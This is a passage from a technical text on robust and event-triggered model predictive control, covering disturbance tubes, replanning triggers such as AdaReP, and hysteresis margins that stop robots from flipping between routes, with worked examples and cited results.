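To see why the second condition works, suppose that each undisturbed step lowers the value $V$ by at least a tenth. If $V$ is continuous, a small disturbance can raise it only slightly, say by at most 0.05. Then

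$$V^+ \le 0.9V + 0.05,$$

so $V$ keeps falling while it is above 0.5, and once below 0.5 it stays there. Smaller disturbances bring the system closer to its target. If $V$ has a jump, even a tiny disturbance may raise it by a large amount, and the argument fails.

Findeisen, Imsland and colleagues, in *Towards a Sampled-Data Theory for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, prove a similar result for controllers that follow each plan for a while before measuring again. After a time $\tau$, the real state differs from the prediction by at most

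$$\frac{p}{L}\left(e^{L\tau} - 1\right),$$

where $p$ is the largest disturbance and $L$ limits how fast neighbouring paths can separate. With $p = 0.1$ and $L = 1$ per second, the difference is at most 0.01 after a tenth of a second, 0.17 after one second and 1.9 after three. The result also covers small errors by the optimiser, so the planner needn't find the exact best plan. Findeisen and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to calculate how large a disturbance a given controller can tolerate.

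A plan can keep changing even when the value function is continuous. In the two-route example, the length of the best route varies continuously, but small camera errors still make the robot switch sides repeatedly. Inherent robustness is stability in the control engineer's sense, which doesn't rule out thrashing.

### A robust controller whose value function jumps

A continuous value function is sufficient but not necessary. Allan and Rawlings (2018), in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, studied a well-known difficult system in which one input moves two states:

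$$x_1^+ = x_1 + u, \qquad x_2^+ = x_2 + u^3.$$

Only a discontinuous control law can stabilise a system in which each input $u$ adds $u$ to $x_1$ and $u^3$ to $x_2$. A planner for this system looks three steps ahead, must end at the origin, and minimises the sum of the squares of both states and the input over those steps. From (3, 3), the best plan is to apply −1 three times, which gives a total of 31. If $x_2$ is slightly below 3, no similar plan reaches the origin. The inputs must still add up to −3, but their cubes must now add up to slightly more than −3, which is impossible unless at least one input is positive. The best plan becomes roughly −4, 5, −4, with a total of about 7,900.

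Allan and Rawlings proved that the controller is nevertheless robust. The first input always takes the system to a state from which two more inputs can reach the origin. These states lie away from the curve where the cost jumps, and the gap grows with distance from the origin. For instance, the first input from (3, 3) leads to (2, 2), which is more than half a unit from the curve. A small disturbance can therefore push the system across the curve only near the origin, where the jump is also small. In Teel's example, the first input takes the system exactly onto the line where the cost jumps, so any disturbance to $x_1$ matters. Allan and Rawlings expect their condition to be hard to check for other systems.

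Keeping part of the old plan can also provide robustness. Allan and colleagues proved that a controller without hard state constraints can tolerate small disturbances even if it never finds the best plan. At each step, the controller takes the unused part of its old plan and adds one step of the control rule for the terminal region. It adopts a new plan only if it is at least as good as this extended plan by the controller's objective. The extended plan stays valid under small disturbances because the terminal rule moves states at the edge of the region into its interior, which leaves room for error.

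### Wrong models and learned models

Unlike the disturbance from a gust of wind, a model's error may disappear at the target. For example, if a vehicle's motor is stronger than the model assumes, the error is zero when the vehicle is at rest. The usual theorems guarantee only that the system ends up near its target, but in such cases it can reach the target exactly. Kuntz and Rawlings prove this for MPC with quadratic costs and smooth dynamics, provided that the model error is small enough and the target remains a point of rest. They give a counterexample showing that the result can fail with other costs. They leave out hard constraints on the state because ordinary MPC can't guarantee that the system will satisfy them under disturbances.

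In one example, the model is $x^+ = x + u$, but the real input is $k$ times as strong as the model assumes. The controller sets $u = -0.6x$, limited to between $-1$ and $1$. Near the target, each step therefore multiplies $x$ by $1 - 0.6k$. The system settles at the target for any $k$ between 0 and 3.33. If $k$ is 4, it overshoots by more each time until the input limit stops the swings from growing. If $k$ is negative, the input pushes $x$ away from the target, and the distance keeps growing.

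Kuntz and Rawlings note that their theory can also cover models fitted to data, if the estimates are accurate enough. A tube around a learned model's plan could also guarantee that the constraints hold, but the designer needs a bound on the model's error. Suppose the coefficient 1.2 in the earlier example is an estimate that may be off by up to 0.02. Because the state is limited to 5, each prediction is wrong by at most 0.1, and the same tube covers this error if there is no other disturbance. If there is also a disturbance of 0.1, the tube has to be twice as wide, and the limits for the plan shrink to 4.6 and 0.72.

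Such a number is hard to obtain for a neural network. Developers can measure its errors on test data, but it may be much less accurate in states that the data don't include. The planner may choose those states if the network makes them look better than they are. A tube based on test errors is therefore less reliable when the test data poorly cover the states in the plan.

### Large disturbances and separate routes

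The guarantee holds only for disturbances up to the assumed size. In the example, a single disturbance of 0.3 can raise the deviation from 0.2 to 0.4. The correction then needs 0.28 of the input, twice what the designer set aside. The controller may still recover if the plan isn't using its full share of the input at that moment. Designing for larger disturbances leaves less input for the plan. With disturbances of up to 0.5, the tube extends 1.0 to either side and the plan can use only 0.3 of the input.

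If the disturbances have no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, no tube can contain them all. Stochastic MPC requires only that the system stay within its limits with a stated probability, such as 99%. In either case, a deviation larger than the tube allows proves that an assumption was wrong, so it can serve as an event trigger.

A tube also doesn't settle the choice between separate routes. The two-route robot can have a tube around the right-hand path or the left-hand path, but a single tube wide enough for both would include the block. The local feedback keeps the robot on its chosen side only while the nominal plan stays the same. If the planner computes a new nominal plan ten times a second, each camera reading can still send the robot and its tube to the other side. Choosing a new nominal state within the tube doesn't prevent this, because both routes start from the same place.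 The wider block makes it safe for the robot to keep its first choice, but the planner still needs a rule for keeping it.

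## Event-triggered replanning

A tube controller can follow one plan to its end because local feedback corrects small errors. Replanning at every step therefore wastes most of the computation. The controller could instead replan only when something happens that the plan did not allow for.

### Periodic, event-triggered and self-triggered replanning

*Periodic* replanning computes a new plan at fixed intervals, as basic MPC does at every step. *A Decentralized Event-Based Approach for Robust Model Predictive Control* (Sharifi Kolarijani, Bregman and colleagues, 2018) describes two alternatives. In *event-triggered* control, the sensors keep checking a condition, and the planner starts when the system meets it. In *self-triggered* control, the controller sets the time of the next update, typically when it computes a plan.

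The basic event-triggered algorithm has four steps:

1. Measure the state, compute a plan, and store its actions together with the states it predicts.
2. Carry out the next action.
3. Measure the state again and compare it with the prediction for that moment.
4. If the gap exceeds a threshold or the plan has run out, return to step 1. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Take the system from the tube example, $x^+ = 1.2x + u + w$, with a disturbance $w$ of at most 0.1 in size. This time the controller applies the stored inputs without any correction between events. The plan has 15 steps and the threshold is 0.5. As before without feedback, the gap grows by 20% per step, plus the new disturbance:

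| Disturbance at every step | Gap after 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | First event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.54 | Step 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.27 | Step 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Step 14 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None before the plan runs out |

The first row is the worst case, so no event can come before the fourth step. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Event-Triggered Model Predictive Coverage Control with Average Update-Rate Regulation*, give the general bound. After $j$ steps, the gap is at most

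$$\gamma\,(1 + L + L^2 + \cdots + L^{j-1}),$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest disturbance and $L$ is the most by which one step can multiply the distance between two states.

A self-triggered controller can use this bound to schedule its next plan. In the example, it would replan after three steps, because the gap might pass 0.5 at the fourth. It needs no measurements in between, which saves energy if the sensors are wireless. However, it replans every three steps even when there is no disturbance, and it cannot react to a disturbance larger than it assumed. An event-triggered controller avoids both problems, but it has to keep measuring.

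### Deriving the threshold from a guarantee

With a threshold of 0.5, the gap can still exceed 0.5. If the gap is exactly 0.5 at one check, the controller continues, and the gap can reach $1.2 \times 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.7$ by the next check. The plan therefore needs a safety margin of 0.7.

A designer can also work in the other direction, from the margin to the threshold. In the tube example, no controller could guarantee a return from a state beyond 4.5. A new plan must therefore start at or below 4.5. If the old plan predicts that the next state will be $\hat{x}$, the current threshold $\theta$ has to satisfy

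$$\hat{x} + 1.2\,\theta + 0.1 \le 4.5.$$

The threshold can be 2.0 when the predicted state is 2.0, and 0.5 when the predicted state is 3.8. At a predicted state of 4.3, it shrinks to 0.08, so a single disturbance can trigger a new plan. A constant threshold has to be small enough for the most dangerous part of the plan, even though the same deviation can be harmless in other parts.

This limit applies only to deviations away from the target. A deviation towards the target can be much larger without making the next plan impossible.

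Sharifi Kolarijani and colleagues extend this reasoning to linear systems with several states. Their controller draws a box around each predicted state and replans when the real state leaves its box. The boxes preserve feasibility and stability for the following reasons:

1. From any state inside a box, the rest of the old plan, with corrections prepared in advance, satisfies all the constraints.
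2. When the state leaves its box, it was still inside the previous box one step earlier. Only one further disturbance has acted on it.
3. The planner has already tightened its constraints to leave room for one disturbance, so a corrected version of the old plan is still valid.
4. The new plan is at least as good as this corrected version. Its cost is therefore lower than the cost at the last event by at least the cost of the steps carried out since then.

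The cost measures how far the states and inputs are from their target ranges. Because it falls from one event to the next, the system converges to those ranges.

In simulations of an unstable chemical reactor, the controller solved fewer planning problems than standard MPC, and the reactor behaved almost identically. Each sensor can check its own side of the box without knowing the other measurements, which suits large plants with scattered sensors. The drawback is that the controller must solve an extra optimisation problem at every event to find the boxes. The box with the largest volume can also have almost no tolerance in one direction, so Sharifi Kolarijani and colleagues offer a second measure of size that favours more even boxes.

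This approach requires a model with a known error. Onoue and Hashimoto (2021), in *Learning-based Event-triggered MPC with Gaussian processes under terminal constraints*, derive a threshold from feasibility for a system whose dynamics the controller has to learn. They use Gaussian-process regression, which estimates the dynamics from data and how uncertain that estimate is. Their guarantee holds only once the uncertainty is small enough, because model errors reduce the margin. In the example above, an additional model error of up to 0.05 per step would lower the threshold at a predicted state of 3.8 from 0.5 to 0.46.

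### Deviation, cost and feasibility

The most common trigger is a gap between the predicted and measured state, but this gap may have little to do with the plan's objective. In *Experiments with Tractable Feedback in Robotic Planning under Uncertainty* (Gul Mohamed, Chakravorty and Shell, 2020), the robot instead replans when the cost it has incurred so far exceeds the predicted cost by a set percentage. Between replans, local feedback keeps it near its planned path.

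One study simulated a car-like robot with random errors in its speed and steering, and compared event-triggered replanning with model predictive control (MPC), which replanned at every step. When the errors had a standard deviation of 10% of the largest possible input, the event-triggered robot did as well as MPC with far less computation. Loosening the threshold didn't affect path quality unless the planning horizon was very short. At 70%, the event-triggered robot came close to MPC only with a tight threshold, which saved little computation. A looser threshold saved more but led to worse paths. At still higher noise levels, planning far ahead brought no benefit, and in a test with three robots, MPC did better with a horizon of 7 steps than with 35. When noise is this high, shortening the plans can save computation without replanning less often.

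A threshold set as a percentage of the accumulated cost also becomes less sensitive as the task goes on. At 2%, an overrun of 0.1 triggers an event when the predicted cost so far is 5, but the overrun must reach 2 when the predicted cost is 100.

A third kind of trigger checks whether the rest of the plan can still work. PLANEX did this with its kernels, and a robot can do it by testing its remaining path against the latest map. The three triggers respond to different problems:

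| What happens to the two-route robot | State deviation | Accumulated cost | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bump pushes it 30 cm sideways on open floor | Fires | Fires only if the detour is costly | Does not fire |
| A slippery floor doubles its energy use, but it stays on its path | Does not fire | Fires | Does not fire unless the battery will run out |
| Someone puts a chair on the path ahead | Does not fire until the robot hits it | Does not fire until the robot hits it | Fires |
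| Someone removes the block, opening a shorter route | Does not fire | Does not fire | Does not fire |

A designer can combine the three triggers so that any one of them starts a computation. No combination covers the case in the last row of the table, because the old plan still works exactly as predicted.

### Holding the average rate to a target

A designer who sets a fixed threshold cannot know how often the planner will run. Zhu and colleagues tried 36 fixed thresholds on a simulated nonlinear system and found that the average time between plans stayed flat within some ranges of thresholds and jumped between those ranges.

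Their method adjusts the threshold after every event. If $\alpha$ is the target number of steps between plans, $\Delta$ is the number since the last plan, and $\eta$ is a small step size, then

$$\text{new threshold} = \text{old threshold} + \eta\,(\alpha - \Delta).$$

With a threshold of 0.50, a target of 6 steps and $\eta = 0.01$, an event after 4 steps raises the threshold to 0.52, while an event after 9 steps lowers it to 0.47.

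The average converges to the target without any knowledge of how disturbances are distributed. Adding up the first $i$ adjustments gives

$$\text{average interval} = \alpha + \frac{\text{first threshold} - \text{current threshold}}{\eta\, i}.$$

The threshold stops rising once it exceeds the largest possible gap, because intervals are then at least as long as the target. If it falls below zero, it triggers a new plan at the next step, which raises it again. The threshold is therefore bounded, so the numerator is too, and the fraction shrinks to zero as $i$ grows. Some error remains over a finite run. With a target of 5.5 steps, intervals in runs of 1,000 steps averaged about 5.4 to 5.7 steps, depending on the first threshold.

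In the main experiment, five simulated robots spread out over a square so that the most important places were close to a robot. One of three important places moved in short bursts. Zhu and colleagues had chosen the initial threshold in trials where this place moved at 0.6 metres per second, then raised its speed to 1 metre per second. The robots planned an average of 266.7 times per run with a fixed threshold and 204.7 times with an adaptive one, against a target of 200.

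They also compared each run with periodic schedules that had the same number of plans. The adaptive trigger covered the important places better in all ten runs. When the threshold started from zero, the cost was 5.0% lower than with the matching periodic schedules, so the timing of the plans mattered as well as their number. They did not compare the trigger with replanning at every step, so it is unclear how much performance the robots lost by planning only about once every six steps.

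The target is an average, so the robot can still replan several times in quick succession and overload the computer. The target also acts as a minimum, because if the predictions are perfect, the threshold keeps falling until it triggers plans the robot doesn't need.

The adjustment can also conflict with a safety guarantee. In the earlier example, a plan with a margin of 0.7 needs a threshold of 0.5 or less, but when disturbances are frequent, the adjustment would raise the threshold above 0.5 to save computation. Zhu and colleagues leave safety to the planner and assume it always supplies a plan the robot can execute for long enough. A designer could cap the threshold at the safe value, but then the average might miss its target.

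### AdaReP and learned world models

Event triggers can save the most computation when each plan requires a lot of it. One example is planning with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change after a given action. The planner may have to query the model thousands of times to compare possible sequences of actions. *AdaReP* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a trigger for such planners that requires no change to the model and no further training.

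They first derive bounds on *regret*, here the extra cost compared with a controller that knows the true dynamics. Suppose the controller follows every plan for $m$ steps. If each step can multiply an error by up to $L$, the bound grows with $mL^{2m}$. For $L = 1.2$, this factor is 1.4 when $m = 1$, 17 when $m = 4$ and 148 when $m = 8$. With a fixed threshold $\epsilon$ over $T$ steps, the bound depends on

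$$L^2\,(E + \epsilon E + \epsilon^2 T),$$

where $E$ measures the model's accumulated prediction error. The same tolerance therefore does more harm when the system is more sensitive.

AdaReP lowers the threshold when the gap or the sensitivity rises:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_0\, e^{-\alpha_\delta d}\, e^{-\alpha_L \hat{L}}.$$

Here $d$ is the average gap between prediction and measurement over recent steps. The estimated sensitivity $\hat{L}$ is the distance the state moves in a step divided by the size of the action, also averaged over recent steps. The designer chooses $\epsilon_0$, $\alpha_\delta$ and $\alpha_L$.

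With $\epsilon_0 = 0.5$, $\alpha_\delta = 1$ and $\alpha_L = 0.5$, a steady gap of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 1 give a threshold of 0.25. The gap is below the threshold, so the robot keeps its plan. If the sensitivity rises to 2, the threshold falls to 0.15 and the robot replans, although the gap is the same. When a robot opens a door, for example, the sensitivity is higher near the hinge, where a small movement of the arm turns the door a long way, so AdaReP replans more often there than near the handle.

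The exponential form limits the regret because it shrinks faster than $L^2$ grows. As a result, the terms in the bound that depend on the threshold no longer increase with the sensitivity.

Cheng and colleagues tested AdaReP against replanning at every step:

| Test | Reduction in model queries | Reduction in running time | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven simulated desk tasks, first video model | 59.2% | 57.8% | Success rate at most 0.02 lower |
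| Seven simulated desk tasks, second video model | 34.9% | 31.5% | Success rate at most 0.02 lower |
| 30 simulated control tasks | 54.5% | 50.3% | Average score closely matched |
| Real robot arm, 50 trials | Over 80% | Not reported | 36 successes, compared with 34 |

On the desk tasks, Cheng and colleagues tuned every method so that its success rate fell by no more than 0.02, then compared the number of queries. The small loss in success is therefore a condition of the test. AdaReP needed fewer queries than the best fixed interval or fixed threshold. No single fixed setting worked well for every task and model.

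On the real arm, AdaReP used far fewer queries than replanning at every step in all tasks. Opening a door by 90 degrees took 14,000 queries instead of 159,000, and moving and turning a T-shaped block took 115,000 instead of 834,000. The success rates are less certain. Their 95% confidence intervals are 0.58 to 0.83 for AdaReP and 0.54 to 0.79 for replanning at every step, so AdaReP could still succeed moderately less often.

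The guarantee also assumes an idealised version of the method, in which the measured gap is always at least a fixed fraction of the model's hidden prediction error. This assumption can fail when the model is wrong about something later in the plan, such as the weight of an object the arm has not yet lifted. The sensitivity estimate can also be too high, because an object that is already sliding moves a long way after a small action, even if the action had no effect on it.

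### Learning when to call the planner

A developer can train a trigger instead of writing one by hand. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) give an agent a fast learned policy, which picks the next action immediately but is reliable only in situations similar to those it was trained on, and a planner, which works everywhere but takes time. A second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses between a single fast action and a short, medium or long plan.

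This second policy receives the fast policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal, its own previous choice, and a short history of all three. The uncertainty comes from the combined output of four copies of the fast policy, which run in parallel. The second policy doesn't receive the full state because it might then fail in unfamiliar situations, as the fast policy does.

Every action costs one unit of time, and every planned step costs another half. A ten-step plan therefore costs 15 units. The table compares the learned choice with the best fixed rule, such as always making a medium plan:

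| Task | Learned choice, average cost | Best fixed rule, average cost | Share of choices that were fast actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 44.7 | 44% |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 27.2 | 24% |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 12.2 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Steering round obstacles | 39.6 | 41.2 | 20% |

The learned choice was best in all five tasks, but by very different amounts. Its average cost over the tasks rose from 24.1 to 43.5 without the history as an input, and to 36.8 without the uncertainty. In the box task, though, the agent did better without the distance to the goal.

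When Labiosa and Hanna added noise to the actions, the share of fast actions rose from about 45% to 70%, and the share of long plans fell from roughly 20% to 5%. Noise harms long plans most because the agent carries out each plan to the end without checking it. Since the agent chooses the plan length in advance, the method is closer to self-triggered than to event-triggered replanning. Labiosa and Hanna also gave the planner an accurate model and did not compare their method with an ordinary event trigger. Their experiments show that a learned choice can beat a fixed rule, but a simple threshold on the fast policy's uncertainty might have done as well.

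### Replanning while the old plan is still running

We have so far ignored the time it takes to compute a new plan. If planning takes two seconds and the robot drives at one metre per second, the robot will have moved two metres by the time the plan is ready. A plan that starts from the robot's position at the time of the event will already be out of date.

A robot could stop and wait while the planner works on a new plan, but a drone or a car at speed may not be able to. The robot usually keeps following the old plan instead, and the new one branches off from it at some later point. *Choosing the Initial State for Online Replanning*, by Fickert, Gavran and colleagues, examines how to choose that point. It should be late enough that the new plan is ready before the robot gets there, but any later and the robot spends longer than necessary on a plan already known to be worse.

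Many systems start the search from the state they expect to reach after a fixed delay. Fickert and colleagues instead start it from several future states, called branching points, at once. For each possible plan, the search adds up the time until the branching point, the time from there to the current point in the search, and an estimate of the remaining time to the goal. It rules out any branching point that the agent is likely to pass before the search ends.

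Suppose the agent could branch off from its current plan in one, three or six seconds, and the search for a new plan will probably take two, which rules out branching at one second. If the new plan would last another ten seconds after branching at three, or another nine after branching at six, the totals are 13 and 15 seconds. Branching at three seconds is therefore better, but if the search runs past that point, the agent has to branch at six.

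Missing a branching point can lead to a long detour. In one example, a truck receives an order to pick up a parcel just as it approaches the nearest turning point. If the planner finishes a moment too late, the truck has to drive on to the next turning point and come back. A variant of the method also considers states that the truck has already passed but can return to.

In tests on problems adapted from the International Planning Competition, the method reached goals sooner than methods that used a fixed delay or a prediction of the planning time. It can't guarantee the best plan, because it can lose time on searches that lead nowhere. But if its estimates are never too pessimistic, the first plan it finds is at least as good as any it would find by searching longer.

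Even when planning is fast, the starting point of each new path matters. In *Online Trajectory Generation with Distributed Model Predictive Control for Multi-Robot Motion Planning*, Luis, Vukosavljev and Schoellig (2019) computed new paths for a swarm of drones five times a second. A drone always lags a little behind the moving point it is following. If each new path starts from the drone's measured position, that point jumps back to the drone every time, and the drone jitters and slows down. They therefore start each new path from the point's planned position on the previous path, and use the drone's measured state only when they detect a disturbance.

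A simple limit on the lag didn't detect problems well, because the lag varies a lot in normal flight. The trigger instead divides the fifth power of the lag by the drone's speed, with signs that show whether the drone is catching up. With the settings used, a drone half a metre behind that is catching up at 0.5 metres per second counts as normal. If the drone is the same distance behind but almost stationary, something is probably holding it back, and the path restarts from the drone's current position. In an experiment, a person pushed a drone around in flight, and it resumed its task each time the person let go.

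### Drift, missed opportunities and noise

A slow drift can stay below the threshold indefinitely. With the feedback from the tube example, a constant disturbance of 0.1 produces a gap that settles at 0.2, so it never reaches a threshold of 0.5. In the unstable system at the start of this section, however, even a disturbance of 0.01 eventually triggers an event, because the gap keeps growing.

The rate-regulated trigger would eventually detect a small but lasting error. With a target of 6 steps and plans that run out after 15, each uneventful plan lowers the threshold by 0.09, so after four plans it has fallen from 0.5 to 0.14. An accumulated cost can also reveal such an error. But if the model is wrong, for example because a motor is weaker than it assumes, a new plan from the same model will drift in the same way, so the controller also needs to correct the model.

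A new opportunity may cause no prediction error. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the robots moved exactly as predicted, so a trigger based on prediction error alone would never have fired, even as the important place moved away. Their trigger also measured how far the best position for each robot had shifted since the last plan. This works when the planner needs little computation to find a sign that the task has changed. In other cases, the override rules from Tileworld or a limit on the age of a plan can prompt the planner to reconsider its plan. With an age limit of ten seconds, the robot may notice an opportunity up to ten seconds late.

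Noise causes the opposite problem, false alarms, when the gap is close to the threshold. Suppose the real gap stays at 0.45, the threshold is 0.5, and each measurement is off by a random amount of up to 0.1 either way. A quarter of the readings will exceed the threshold, so the chance of at least one false alarm in eight checks is 90%. AdaReP had this problem with images. When Cheng and colleagues added noise or blur, the robot replanned more often even though its predictions of the state were accurate. The success rate held up, but much of the saving disappeared.

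Averaging several readings reduces false alarms but delays real ones. AdaReP worked well when it averaged over 8 to 16 steps. It replanned erratically with five or fewer and reacted slowly with many more. In the unstable example, a one-step delay increases the largest possible gap from 0.7 to 0.94, so the plan needs a wider margin.

### Why a trigger does not stop flips

An event trigger makes the robot replan less often, which gives it fewer chances to switch plans. The trigger doesn't limit how much each new plan can differ from the old one.

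Suppose the two-route robot has just set off towards the right-hand side of the block, with a trigger that fires when it is more than three centimetres from its predicted position. A wheel slips, and after a tenth of a second the robot has covered five centimetres instead of ten. The delay doesn't affect which side is better, but it fires the trigger, and the planner starts from scratch with the latest camera reading. That reading happens to place the block two centimetres right of centre instead of two centimetres left. The left-hand route now looks 1.2 centimetres shorter, so the robot changes sides.

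A better threshold would not have prevented this, because the trigger correctly detected that the robot had fallen behind. Cheng and colleagues count queries and successes but do not measure how much each new plan differs from the last, so their results don't show that AdaReP prevents such flips. To prevent them, the robot has to compare the new plan with the old one and switch only if the improvement exceeds a set margin.

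## Hysteresis and switching margins

A thermostat with a single threshold of 20 °C turns the heating on below that temperature and off above it. If the thermometer can be wrong by 0.3 degrees, the heating may switch at every reading when the room is at 20 °C. Most thermostats therefore use two thresholds. The heating might come on below 19.5 °C, go off above 20.5 °C, and stay as it is in between. At 20 °C it can be on or off, depending on which threshold the room passed last. This is called hysteresis. It makes the heating switch less often but lets the temperature swing by about a degree.

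A planner with hysteresis adopts a new plan only if

$$J(\text{current plan}) - J(\text{new plan}) > m,$$

where $J$ is the cost of completing a plan from the present state and $m$ is the *switching margin*. The planner has to calculate both costs from the latest measurements. Suppose the current plan had a cost of 10 when the planner adopted it, and the floor has since become slippery. The plan now costs 13 and a new one costs 11. A planner that compared 11 with the stored figure of 10 would miss the improvement.

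With a margin of 5 centimetres, the two-route robot would have stayed on the right when its wheel slipped, because the left-hand route looked only 1.2 centimetres shorter. The event trigger would still have made the robot compute that route.

### How large the margin has to be

Let $E$ be the largest error in the estimated difference in length between two routes. The robot switches to the left route only if it looks shorter by more than $m$, so the left route must really be shorter by more than $m - E$. Likewise, the robot switches back only if the right route is really shorter by more than $m - E$. If $m$ is at least $E$, these can't both be true unless the real difference in length changes.

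This argument still holds as the robot moves. Driving a metre along a route shortens that route by a metre and shortens the alternative by at most a metre, so the chosen route's lead never shrinks. In a static room, the robot therefore switches at most once.

For the two-route robot, a camera error of one centimetre changes the estimated difference by up to 2.4 centimetres close to the block. With camera errors of up to two centimetres, $E$ is 4.8 centimetres, so a margin of 5 centimetres is enough. The robot may then stay on a route that is really almost 10 centimetres longer than the other, which is 1% of its drive. If switching itself has a cost, as in the economic models of inaction, the designer adds it to the margin.

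### Why faster replanning can make noise more harmful

Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues (2007), in *Hybrid MPC*, showed that no controller without memory can avoid this problem, however cleverly it chooses. Their argument concerns a vehicle that can move by at most $\delta$ per step and has to pass above or below an obstacle:

1. Without noise, every position leads the vehicle either above or below. Call the two sets of positions A and B. Between them lies a boundary.
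2. Suppose the vehicle is in A, less than $\delta$ from a position $z$ in B. An error smaller than $\delta$ can make the sensor report $z$.
3. The controller then makes the move that is right for $z$. From $z$, this move would lead to another position in B.
4. If the real vehicle lands in B, it has crossed the boundary during a step of at most $\delta$, so it is still within $\delta$ of it.
5. If it lands in A, the boundary lies between its real position and the position in B that it would have reached from $z$. These are less than $\delta$ apart, so the vehicle is again within $\delta$ of the boundary.

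The same thing can happen at every step. The errors can hold the vehicle near the boundary until it hits the obstacle, or keep it from ever getting past.

At one metre per second, a robot that replans ten times a second moves ten centimetres per step, and errors of up to ten centimetres can trap it. If it replans a hundred times a second, errors of one centimetre can trap it. A vehicle with a single target and no obstacle doesn't get trapped this way. It ends up near the target, at a distance proportional to the noise, however short its steps are.

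The argument assumes exactly the wrong error at every step, which random noise rarely produces. But it applies to every controller that uses only the latest measurement, including MPC with a continuous value function. Such a controller tolerates some noise, but the amount it tolerates may shrink as the time step gets shorter.

One remedy is to carry out several steps of each plan before measuring again, so that the vehicle gets clear of the boundary. Developers of learned robot policies often do this too. But the vehicle cannot react to a real change in the meantime. Tuna and colleagues therefore propose two controllers that measure at every step but store their earlier decisions.

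### MPC with memory

The first controller remembers the next $M$ actions of its plan. At each step, it does the following:

1. Measure the state and find the best plan. Call its cost $V$.
2. Find the best plan that begins with the $M$ remembered actions. Call its cost $W$.
3. If $W \le \mu V$, carry out the first remembered action. Otherwise, carry out the first action of the best plan.
4. Remember the next $M$ actions of whichever plan supplied that action.

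The ratio $\mu > 1$ sets the margin. If $\mu = 1.4$ and the best plan costs 10, the controller keeps its remembered actions until keeping them would raise the cost above 14.

Tuna and colleagues tested the method on a vehicle whose way to the target is blocked by a moving obstacle. The obstacle moves to stay in front of the vehicle, but it can go only one unit to either side of the centre. Under ordinary MPC, the vehicle sets off to the right and the obstacle follows one step behind. Going left then looks better, so the vehicle turns back, the obstacle follows again, and the vehicle never gets closer to the target. With five remembered actions and $\mu = 1.4$, the vehicle keeps going right and gets past. This works because the obstacle can't follow the vehicle far enough, and it might not work if the obstacle could move without limit.

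### MPC with logic

The second controller remembers only which option it has chosen, such as "pass above". Each option $q$ has its own cost function, and $V_q$ is the cost of the best plan for that option. The controller switches to the best option only if

$$V_q > \mu\, V_{\text{best}}.$$

The controller still computes a new plan at every step within its chosen option. The two-route robot could use this rule to keep adjusting its turning point as the camera readings improve, while staying on the same side of the block.

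The rule also works when two options lead to the same physical result. A motor can swing a pendulum upright either clockwise or anticlockwise, and near the position where both directions are equally good, noise can keep an ordinary controller from settling on one. Tuna and colleagues treated the upright position as two separate targets, one for each direction. The controller's tolerance for noise then depended on $\mu$ and no longer on how often it took measurements, provided that its predictions covered the same length of time.

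The memory method is easier to add to an existing controller than the logic method because the designer doesn't have to define the options. But it is hard to tune, since a larger $\mu$ or a longer memory doesn't always make the controller more robust. With the logic method, a larger $\mu$ never reduces the tolerance for noise, though it can slow the system down. Tuna and colleagues proved that when there is no noise, both controllers reach the target if they plan far enough ahead. Their general argument for greater robustness relies on plausible assumptions, and they describe their findings as preliminary.

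A margin set as a ratio also shrinks as the task nears its end. With $\mu = 1.2$, the controller lets the current plan exceed the best plan's cost by 2 when that cost is 10, but by only 0.2 when it is 1. Sensor errors may not shrink with the margin, so a fixed margin can work better near the goal.

### Fifty thousand runs for each setting

Tuna and colleagues measured the effect of the margin with a simple simulated vehicle. At each step it moves forward by $\delta$ and either up or down by the same amount. A block one unit high is centred on its path, so the vehicle crashes if its height $y$ is between −0.5 and 0.5 when it reaches the block.

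The cost of each step is $e^{y}$ for the option of passing below and $e^{-y}$ for passing above. Adding up the steps gives the same factor in both cases, so

$$\frac{V_{\text{below}}}{V_{\text{above}}} = e^{2y}.$$

A vehicle heading down therefore switches to heading up only if $e^{2y} > \mu$, or $y > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\mu$. A vehicle heading up switches only if $y < -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\mu$. The vehicle keeps its choice in the band between these heights, which has width $\ln\mu$.

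The vehicle started 1.5 units in front of the block, close to the centre line, and each height measurement had a random error of up to 0.8 either way. The table gives the results for the longest and shortest steps tested, with 50,000 runs per setting:

| Band width | $\mu$ | Crashes, step 0.1 | Switches per run, step 0.1 | Crashes, step 0.001 | Switches per run, step 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
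| 0 | 1.00 | 5,110 | 2.61 | 6,125 | 263 |
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 3,248 | 1.75 | 4,144 | 169 |
| 0.50 | 1.65 | 1,575 | 1.13 | 2,638 | 101 |
| 0.75 | 2.12 | 428 | 0.70 | 1,189 | 48.6 |
| 1.00 | 2.72 | 47 | 0.46 | 298 | 17.7 |
| 1.25 | 3.49 | 1 | 0.34 | 17 | 3.92 |
| 1.50 | 4.48 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.54 |

Without a band, the vehicle changed direction at about one step in six at both step lengths, so making the steps a hundred times shorter produced a hundred times as many switches. Crashes rose by only a fifth, because random errors partly cancel out and do not hold the vehicle at the boundary as the worst-case errors would. At a band width of 1.0, the shorter steps raised the number of crashes from 47 to 298, because a vehicle that measures more often has more chances to meet one of the rare errors large enough to cross the band.

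Tuna and colleagues also guarantee that noise never makes the vehicle crash if the errors are at most half the band width $s$ and the vehicle starts more than $(1+s)/2$ in front of the block. A vehicle heading down switches only if it measures a height above $s/2$, so its real height must be above zero. It then climbs, so its height can't fall far enough below zero to make it switch back. At worst, it starts at a height of $s/2$, heads down because of a wrong first reading, and turns just before the centre line. After descending $s/2$, it has to climb half a unit to clear the block, for a total of $(1+s)/2$.

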